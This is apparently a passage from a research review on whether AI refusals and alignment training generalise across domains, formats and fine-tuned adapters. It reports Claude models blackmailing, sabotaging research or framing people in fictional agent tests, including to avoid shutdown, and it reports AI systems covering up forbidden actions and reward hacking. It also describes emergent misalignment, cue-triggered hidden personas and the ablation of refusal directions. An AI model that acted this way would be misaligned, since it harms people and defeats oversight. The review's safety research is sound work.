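DREAM could have an unfortunate side effect on norms. It restores an entry's weight only if the entry is stable and has also proved useful. Under its formula, an entry that raises no suspicion but has no record of usefulness fades according to

w_new = w_old × e^(−0.4)

at the decay setting that worked best on those health records. After five rounds, such an entry would keep about 14% of its original weight. A rule about deletion may go unused for months and still be essential on the day it applies. Liu and colleagues tested medical queries, general questions and cooperating agents, so it is an open question whether rarely used rules would fade like this in practice.

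### Recalling a policy without looking it up

A developer can avoid the lookup by training the policy into the model. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which does this for reasoning models, models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. To prepare training examples, OpenAI gave a model requests together with the policy text for each request's category, such as self-harm or weapons. The model reasoned about how the policy applied and then answered. OpenAI trained the model on the reasoning and answers but left out the policy text, so the model learned to recall the policy on its own. OpenAI then trained it further with reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the method outperformed earlier ones.

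Including every policy in every prompt would remove the need for both training and searching, but it would bring back the problems with long written instructions that MOSAIC was designed to avoid. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) adds that such prompts are slow to process.

If the model learned a policy in training, the text can't be missed by a search or dropped from a summary. In the formula for the chance that a rule works, a single chance of correct recall replaces s, r and k. But errors may be harder to trace. After a failed lookup, an operator can check which entries the search returned, whereas if the model misremembers a policy, the error may show only in its written reasoning, if at all. For example, when the nurse asks about an overdose, the model might recall the rule against giving lethal doses but forget an exception for clinicians.

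Later research bears on wrong recall only indirectly. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) started models with flawed reasoning about safety and trained them to recover. The models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests, even on prompts without a flawed start. This suggests models can learn to correct flawed reasoning, but because the researchers supplied the flaws, the results don't show how often a model misremembers a policy on its own. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether safety-trained models can reason robustly about safety in varied settings. A direct test would compare the policy a model states in its reasoning with the actual text, then check whether supplying that text changes the answer.

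A model can't have been trained on a rule that one user made up this morning. If a hospital changes its policy on discussing overdoses, it can edit a memory entry in a minute, whereas a model trained on the old policy may keep using it until someone retrains the model.

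## Does a refusal learned in one domain carry over to others?

Developers can't write a module, a training example or a memory entry for every subject. OpenAI acknowledges that covering each scenario in training gets harder as people find more uses for AI. A gap in coverage does little damage if refusals carry over, so that a model that learned to refuse requests about explosives also refuses requests about tampering with medical devices. Otherwise, anyone who finds the gap can get a harmful answer.

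To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and then decline it. One of these abilities may carry over to a new domain without the other. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described how safety training can fail to carry over and called this mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more subjects, languages and formats than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse.

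### One refusal direction or many?

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing the direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If refusals in every domain depend on this same direction, a request in a new domain only has to activate it for the model to refuse.

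Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, tested whether this holds for other kinds of refusal. They built 11 sets of prompts. Six covered safety and policy, including hate speech, crime and professional advice. Two asked for things the model can't do or treated it as a person, and two were too vague or incomplete to answer. The last contained harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. For each set s they computed a direction

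r_s = μ_s − μ_harmless

where μ_s is the average activation over 32 prompts from the set and μ_harmless is the average over 32 harmless prompts.

In Gemma 2 9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of 53 to 66 degrees. Several pairs were almost at right angles. The safety and policy directions resembled each other more than they resembled the directions for missing information or ability.

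A similarity of 0.5 might suggest that refusals have a lot in common, but the method could produce it by itself. Ten of the 11 directions subtract an average from the same pool of harmless prompts. Take three averages a, b and c that have nothing in common, so that they are perpendicular and equally long. Then

cos(a − c, b − c) = |c|² / (√2|c| × √2|c|) = 1/2

because both differences contain −c. The typical similarities therefore say little about whether refusals share a mechanism. The grouping of safety refusals is more informative, since the common subtraction affects nearly all the pairs alike.

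Changing the activations gives better evidence. Joad and colleagues used 100 prompts that a model should decline and 100 harmless ones, selected so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations raised refusals to 92–100% on the first group and 93–100% on the second. The researchers conclude that the directions all work like a single control that makes refusal more or less likely.

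Near 100%, though, different directions would look alike even if they worked differently, because the model has almost nothing left to refuse. But the researchers report the same trade-off at weaker settings. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which barely affected Qwen-7B-Chat. That model still refused 50% of the first group and 47% of the second.

The directions did produce different explanations. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it isn't human, while some of the policy directions led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers. A steering module built from the wrong kind of refusal could therefore block a dangerous request but give a confusing reason. For example, a nurse who asked about an overdose might be told only that the question was incomplete.

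### A shared core with specific additions

When the researchers removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond their abilities, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

Removing one direction at a time also had a limited effect on a mixed collection of harmful prompts. In Gemma, it turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, and only 2% when the general safety direction was removed. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets turned 81% into answers. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were at most 39% for single directions and 70% for the mixed one. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% in Gemma. The result for the mixed direction is clearer and was similar in all three models.

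A simple calculation shows why a mixture might work better. Suppose each direction consists of a shared core c and a specific part u_s:

r_s = c + u_s

If the two parts are equally long and the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the core, a single direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the core. Averaging 11 directions keeps the core intact but makes most of the specific parts cancel out. The similarity rises to

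1 / √(1 + 1/11) ≈ 0.96

so removing the average removes almost exactly the core.

The researchers also looked for a shared core among the narrow features that sparse autoencoders extract from activations. For each kind of refusal, they picked the ten features that were active much more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. A few features recurred across many kinds, including ones for harmful requests and illicit content. Many others appeared in only one or a few kinds, such as features for terse, confused replies or legal disclaimers. Some of the shared features seemed to concern harm in one dataset and lack of ability in another, so the core may be less unified than it appears from the counts.

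In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied seven categories of harm in two models and found seven features common to all the categories in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing the common features produced many more harmful answers than suppressing the features specific to a category, even when the test requests came from that category. In Llama, suppressing the category-specific features had little effect.

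Yeo and colleagues also found that features for harmful content influence features for refusal. Weakening the harm features suppressed refusal features at a rate of 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for randomly chosen features. They suggest that specific features detect topics such as violence or drugs, then activate shared features that cause the refusal.

On this account, the model will refuse a request about a medical device if the request activates any harm feature that already leads to refusal, so it doesn't need a separate refusal for devices. If the request activates no such feature, the shared refusal features stay inactive, even if they work well on explosives.

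### What remains when general harm is removed

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, examined the specific part more closely. They wrote pairs of prompts with nearly the same topic and wording but different harmful intent. In one pair, one prompt asked for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the other asked for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They used 100 pairs for each of 11 categories of harm, along with 100 pairs drawn from all the categories.

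Subtracting the average activation on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones gave a vector v_c for each category and a general harm vector v_g. The researchers then removed the part of each category vector that pointed along the general one:

ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

Here v̂_g is v_g scaled to length 1, and the dot product measures how far v_c extends in that direction. In two dimensions, if v_g points along the horizontal axis and v_c is (3, 2), the general part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 2). The remainder ṽ_c is at right angles to the general harm direction, v_g. It might contain only the category's topic, or might still contain information about harm.

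Park and colleagues added each remainder to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether those instructions could cause harm. The remainders for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models they tested. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects. The remainders for malware, fraud and financial advice, among others, had little effect, so the harmfulness of these categories seems to lie mostly in the general direction.

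The three models ranked the categories in nearly the same order. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each pair of models. The models came from different companies, so the pattern probably comes from the categories themselves or from text about them rather than from one developer's training.

Refusal was less consistent across models. The correlations between models fell to between 0.59 and 0.80 when the researchers measured how often each remainder made a model refuse harmless instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate and violence raised the share of instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by just 5.1 points, but the model refused 7.1%.

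The test used about 100 instructions, so 1.0% is one refusal and 7.1% is seven. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, but the gap between 60 extra harm judgements and one refusal is very large. Even so, the two abilities are related. Within each model, the categories that raised harm judgements most also tended to raise refusals most, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94.

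The gap in Qwen may also come partly from how the researchers prompted it. In the first test, they asked the model outright whether an instruction could cause harm. In the second, they only gave it the instruction. A model may be able to judge harm when asked, but not do so unprompted, and an ordinary user has no reason to ask.

A specific signal could still lead to a general refusal. Each remainder was at right angles to general harm in the layer where the researchers added it, but most of them made the activations in later layers point more towards general harm, and random directions did so more weakly. A gate that checks for harm at a single layer, such as the one in CAST, may therefore miss a danger that becomes part of the general signal only in a later layer.

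### Producing harm and understanding it

Different kinds of harmful answers also seem to depend on some of the same weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the weights that help a model write such answers. They gave each weight w a score

I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

where L measures how unlikely the model considers a given harmful answer. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly −I(w). A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that helps to produce the answer, because removing it would make the answer less likely.

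The researchers left alone any weights important for ordinary tasks and set the most negative of the rest to zero. They changed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply, even in versions of the models that could no longer refuse, where the answers often turned into incoherent text. The models kept most of their other abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions.

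Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to remove from a model using one category of harmful requests, then tested the model on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Removing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Writing malware is a coding task, so at least some of the weights that produce harmful answers are shared between code and ordinary prose.

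The edited models could still largely recognise harmful requests and explain what made them harmful, although they sometimes refused to discuss the subject until the researchers got past those refusals. The weights that mattered most for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm were mostly different. Further training on harmful examples restored much of the ability to produce harmful answers, so the edit hadn't erased the knowledge behind them.

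A model can understand a danger without refusing to help with it. If someone asks how to tamper with an insulin pump, the model may be able to explain why this could kill a patient and still give the instructions. Testing whether a model can explain a danger therefore doesn't show whether it will refuse.

Alignment training seems to create some of this organisation. Orgad and colleagues compared the published training stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. In the early stages, removing weights reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse more. The effect went beyond refusal only once the developers trained the model to prefer good responses over bad ones. Aligned versions of other models also showed a clearer separation than unaligned ones. The researchers acknowledge that the effects of alignment are hard to distinguish from those of additional training in general. If alignment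 is responsible, a lightly aligned base model may have less shared machinery for a safety module to build on.

When domains share a refusal mechanism, caution can also spread to harmless requests. The edited models more often refused harmless questions about financial advice, which is close to subjects that models learn to refuse.

### Unfamiliar subjects and languages

These studies of model internals mostly used categories of harmful prompts that the models already refused. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt, and Yeo and colleagues kept only categories with a refusal rate above 80%. Their results therefore show what refusals have in common where safety training worked. Behavioural tests are needed to find out whether a model also refuses in a domain that training missed.

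*SafeSwitch* (2025), one of the conditional designs that Kwon and colleagues compared with CAST, trains a separate output layer for refusals. In one experiment, the developers trained SafeSwitch on one of two collections of harmful requests and tested it on both. Training on either collection made the model safer than the original. Training on SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider variety of harms, carried over better than training on the other, and training on both worked best. This is a milder test than leaving out a whole domain, because general collections of harmful requests tend to overlap in subject.

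CAST's reversed rules came closer to that, because they also worked on left-out subjects. But the test measured whether a gate could distinguish an unfamiliar subject from a permitted one, which is easier than distinguishing a harmful request on an unfamiliar subject from a harmless one. For disguised requests, carry-over was often poor. In the RASA experiments, training on one disguise gave little protection against others.

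Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report broader success. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Each method targeted one failure, though, so these results show that a fix can carry over between tests of the same problem, but not whether training against deception makes a model refuse to help with weapons.

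Language is another kind of domain. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) tested two older Claude models in English, Welsh and Tamil, with requests given as text, in one image, or across several images. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model and format | English | Welsh | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, text | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, one image | 10% | 6% | 6% |
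| Claude 3 Haiku, several images | 27% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one image | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several images | 25% | 4% | 0% |

With plain text, Haiku was clearly less safe in Tamil than in English, as mismatched generalisation would predict. Sonnet, the more capable model, showed no real difference. When the request was spread over several images, English was by far the least safe language for both models. The models may have read Welsh and Tamil in images too poorly to give a useful answer of any kind. A low attack success rate in a rare language can therefore reflect limited ability instead of safety.

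A refusal that carries over to a new domain can also reflect blanket refusal. In tests, Claude Sonnet refused 69% of harmless inputs in unusual formats. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* suggests that this happens when a format is more common in safety training than in ordinary training text. The model may then learn to refuse the format itself. Ciphers are a likely example, where the model would refuse harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

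These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. Because of this pattern, developers testing whether refusals carry over to a new language or format still need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and to check that the model understands both.

When a model answers a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, it may have learned nothing that applies, or it may have learned something relevant and failed to use it. Sampling several answers to each request can help to separate these explanations, because a model that refuses in some of its answers has learned to refuse such requests but doesn't do so reliably. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) uses this method with a Llama model trained to refuse illegal requests.

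### From conversation to action

Agents raise a harder problem, because they may have to decide against a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic tested its models in fictional situations where an agent could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes did these things despite their safety training.

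They considered three explanations: the safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered these situations. They now think the gap in coverage was largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. That had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but it didn't carry over well to agents.

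The researchers suggest that in situations training didn't cover, the model reverts to what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests its safer behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character. This model had no value modules, but a detail of the context affected which values it showed, much as a router's choice would.

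The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 further in different ways. The table shows how often the resulting models took a harmful action, averaged over the three kinds of situation.

| Extra training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations, with the right action | 15% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning for the right action | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |
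| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 1% or less |
| The same advice, without the final revision of the responses | 19% |

Surprisingly, about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in nearly the same situations removed only a third of the harmful actions (second row). Examples that also explained why the action was right worked much better.

The advice data was much less similar to the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Yet training on it worked at least as well as training on the largest set of situations like the test, with about 1/28 as much text. It also gave the best overall results in a separate automated assessment of misbehaviour, where training on situations like the test brought no reduction.

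The last row shows that training on the advice data had almost no effect without the final step of preparation, in which Claude reread each conversation with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the response to fit. The subject of the data wasn't enough on its own. The advice data therefore differed from the similar situations in quality as well as domain, and the comparison can't fully separate the two effects. It does show that training can carry over from conversation to action, and that explaining correct behaviour in a different domain may work better than demonstrating it in the right one.

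The effects of two other training methods also carried over. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but a large collection of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These rates come from a different comparison and aren't directly comparable to those in the table. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

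The other method added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations without changing what the user asked. The model never needed the tools, but it improved slightly faster on the tests of harmful actions. Models may partly associate safe behaviour with the format of a conversation, and varying the format could weaken that association.

How a lesson carries over can also depend on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developers intended, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. A few examples can fit many general principles, and the documents seem to influence which principle the model learns from the examples.

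### Does training Claude's character reach every context?

Anthropic's more recent assessment is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is a broad judgement from a statement of research priorities, so it can't be compared directly with the percentages in *Teaching Claude Why*. The two accounts may also describe different things, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their data and highlight the methods that worked best, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Most character training could carry over poorly even if training on a few carefully prepared datasets carries over well.

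Real incidents are another reason for caution. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0% on the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that such a score covers only the situations tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, was trained on situations like those in the tests and had a blackmail rate close to zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

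Finding the cause of a failure may also become harder. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If such a model does something harmful in a new domain, its written reasoning may not show whether it recognised the harm.

### When to expect carry-over

Most of these experiments trained a single set of weights that was active on every input. In a modular system, a refusal can carry over to an unfamiliar subject only if it is in the base model or in a module that the router activates for that subject.

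A model's ability to recognise harm is more likely to carry over, at least when the harm resembles those it has already learned to recognise and the request is in a language it understands well. Whether it acts on that recognition seems to depend more on the setting. Moving from conversation to tool use was enough to expose a serious gap in Claude 4, and an extra category signal changed Qwen's judgements of harm without changing its refusals.

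A developer can measure the two separately. With harmful requests from a domain left out of training, they can ask the model whether each request could cause harm, then make the same requests in new sessions without that question. Suppose the model recognises 90% of them and declines 70% of those it recognises. Assuming that it never refuses a request it hasn't recognised as harmful, its refusal rate is

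0.9 × 0.7 = 63%

A gate that activated a refusal module whenever the model recognised harm could raise the refusal rate to 90%. It couldn't do much about the other 10%, because gates such as the one in *CLEAR* rely on the base model's activations. For those requests, the developer would need training examples from the domain or a separate classifier trained on it. The 90% figure may also overstate how often the model would recognise harm in real use, since the question prompts it to think about harm. Measuring the gate's response to the request without that question would be a stricter test.

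Refusals learned in one domain help a model much less with rules that exist only by agreement. A general idea of harm may carry over from explosives to medical devices, but it gives a model no reason to enforce a company's $100 spending limit or to avoid discussing betting with one group of users. Someone has to give the model such rules, though knowing the reasons behind them might help it apply them to similar cases.

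Carry-over is also sometimes undesirable. A hospital may want its medical module to answer a nurse's question about an overdose frankly, but it would not want the same frankness about how to disable the alarm on an infusion pump.

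## Does training a module for one domain change behaviour elsewhere?

Only the router limits a medical adapter to medical requests. If the router makes a mistake, or an operator assigns adapters by account, the adapter also handles other subjects, and any change it makes to refusals applies there too.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken an aligned model's refusals even when the training data contained nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured which kinds of data do this. Cao, Lyu and colleagues trained adapters for eight chat models on 1,600 examples from each of five ordinary datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions with answers, and those in Code-Alpaca are about programming. Of the other two datasets, one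 contains school maths problems and the other medical exam questions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that four of the models complied with, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | School maths | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 47% | 45% | 39% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 26% | 28% | 28% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
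| Ministral-8B | 24% | 66% | 50% | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The form of the data seems to matter more than the subject. Training on general instructions weakened refusals, while training on maths or medicine mostly did not. One exception was OLMo-2-13B, where maths training raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed could also end up 26 points apart, so an operator who retrains an adapter on the same data needs to test it again.

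The medical result is only mildly reassuring for a value module. Exam questions have short, fixed answers, but a module that gives clinicians frank advice would probably be trained on conversations, which are more like the Alpaca data. Other researchers also got worse results from the same kind of data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary adapter training weakened refusals whether the data was medical questions, maths or general instructions.

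General tests can also miss a weakness inside the module's own field. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues tested five public specialist models built on aligned chat models. Four gave harmful answers to at most 1% of 100 general harmful requests, asked plainly. On harmful requests from their own fields, the rates were 29% and 20% for two medical models, 17% for a legal one and 8% for a financial one. The fifth model, also financial, gave harmful answers to 21% of the general requests and 72% of the financial ones.

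Each field had its own set of prompts, so the figures for medicine and law aren't directly comparable. They also compare each specialist model with a repaired version of itself, not with the original chat model, so some of the weakness may predate the specialisation.

### Has the model forgotten what is harmful?

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its caution. Cao and colleagues tested one form of forgetting, in which the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained probes on each original model's activations to separate the two, then applied the same probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation as

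d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless ones) / pooled standard deviation

and took readings at two points: the last token of the request, and the last token before the answer begins.

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as they had before fine-tuning in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the other models. The representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, and the requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. Most of the separation was lost within the first 200 of the 1,600 training examples.

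So these models apparently still detect the harm but act on it less, much as Qwen judged instructions harmful without refusing them in Park and colleagues' experiments. The evidence is correlational, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Training on answers also generally changes the activations just before an answer, and a probe for the length of the request got worse there too, though its decline followed the loss of refusals less closely.

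With its original threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened models when it read the position just before the answer, but at most 3% when it read the end of the request. A safety gate that reads just before the answer could therefore stop working when the system loads a new adapter, even if the gate is unchanged. Reading the base model with the adapter off, as *CLEAR* does, avoids this.

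### Emergent misalignment

An adapter can also learn something bad. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

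Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes how much the rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. GPT-4o's rate was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a list of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on the same flawed code. In the second control's training data, users requested the flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and what it implied about the assistant's intentions seemed to matter.

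Training on bad advice has the same effect, and it is closer to training a value module. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after training on harmful medical or sports advice, and 35% after training on harmful financial advice.

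Wang and colleagues trained models on synthetic answers that were consistently wrong. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. A medical module trained on records with occasional mistakes is probably at less risk than these rates suggest.

The measurements are also not robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. Training on a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this quick recovery largely disappeared when the researchers equalised the lengths of the responses. Nadaf's own fine-tuned models did not reproduce the original contrast. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for those trained on the educational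 version.

An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. This differs from weakened refusals, which lead a model to help people who ask for something harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures refusal separately from misalignment and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless counterpart. An operator who checks only refusals could miss a module that gives sincere users bad advice.

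### Why does a narrow lesson spread?

Suppose b is a change to the weights that makes the model behave badly everywhere, and c is an additional change that cancels the effect outside medicine. If all the training examples are bad medical advice, the training loss L is about the same with or without c:

L(b) ≈ L(b + c)

Nothing in the data pushes the model to learn c, so the broad change is the simpler solution. This explanation is only a sketch, but it fits the evidence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to separate directions in a model, and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default.

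The sketch doesn't explain why one change should affect medicine, politics and money together. Nadaf describes two possible explanations. In the first, the model treats bad advice as evidence that it is imitating the kind of author who would behave badly on any subject. In the second, fine-tuning happens to alter directions that also control unrelated behaviour.

Several results favour the first explanation. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in four open models by strengthening single features. They searched a million web documents for text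 connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for directions shared across domains before any harmful training. The method compares a model's activations when it reads the same text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. In Qwen2.5-14B, the differences for four unrelated domains overlapped far more than expected by chance. Blocking the shared directions throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

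These experiments covered one model, and the block also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour. They show that the shared directions carry the misalignment, but not that a developer could stop bad training in one domain from affecting behaviour in others.

Nadaf also divided a fixed amount of bad data among four domains. Training on all four together produced more broad misalignment than one would expect from adding up the weight changes from training on each separately. This slightly favours training modules separately, so that errors in one domain's data don't reinforce errors in another's.

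### Fixes that hide the behaviour behind a cue

Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on their test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such fixes with prompts that shared some feature with the harmful training data. The "code format" in the table is an instruction to write the answer as text inside a Python program.

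| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Code format | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Code format | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Mention of a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Code format | Near zero | 0.4% |

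In the original experiments, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding context, which was an early sign that the misalignment depended on context. Training on ordinary chats afterwards removed nearly all the misalignment. When the researchers instead mixed those chats in with the harmful training data, much of the misalignment still appeared when a prompt contained the cue.

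In terms of the sketch, ordinary chats supply the missing examples. The model can fit them by dropping b, but it can also keep b and learn c, which confines the bad behaviour to contexts that resemble the harmful data. In those contexts, the bad behaviour is still broad. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which the 20% that were for fish dishes contained poison. It behaved well on general questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

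A value module is especially prone to this problem. The router activates a medical adapter when a request looks medical, so the cue is present in nearly every request the adapter handles. General questions, which a developer might use to check for broad misalignment, are the least likely to reveal the problem.

The cues that bring out a trained behaviour can also be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem acceptable, then leave it out when people use the model. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned a hidden Hitler persona under an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. The persona almost never appeared without the instruction. It appeared nearly every time with it, and often with an instruction that forbade unexpected characters.

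Inoculation prompting worked better when the model trained on its own answers. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, restoring the instruction produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the model had trained on another model's answers. Training on written reasoning also helped. Anthropic, which has used the method in training Claude, reported that it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. Its training used both the model's own outputs and written reasoning, which may explain part of the difference in results.

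In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern without a planted cue. They gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The models' misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Restoring safety to a finished adapter

An operator who downloads a medical adapter usually has neither its training data nor a way to retrain it. *You Snooze, You Lose* offers a safety repair that needs only the adapter's weights. The researchers trained pairs of adapters in eight fields, with one adapter in each pair trained on the field's data alone and the other on the same data plus safety examples. They then trained a neural network, the translator, to use the first adapter's weights to approximate the second's.

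The final design blends two translators. T₁ makes small changes and preserves expertise, while T₂ makes large changes and pushes harder towards refusal. For each weight matrix W in the adapter, a small router picks a number g between 0 and 1, and the repaired matrix is

W_repaired = (1 − g) T₁(W) + g T₂(W)

Across seven base models, the average attack success rate fell from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on the adapters' own subjects fell by 3.7 points, versus 23 points with T₂ alone. Leaving a whole field out of the translator's training raised attack success on that field by at most about seven points.

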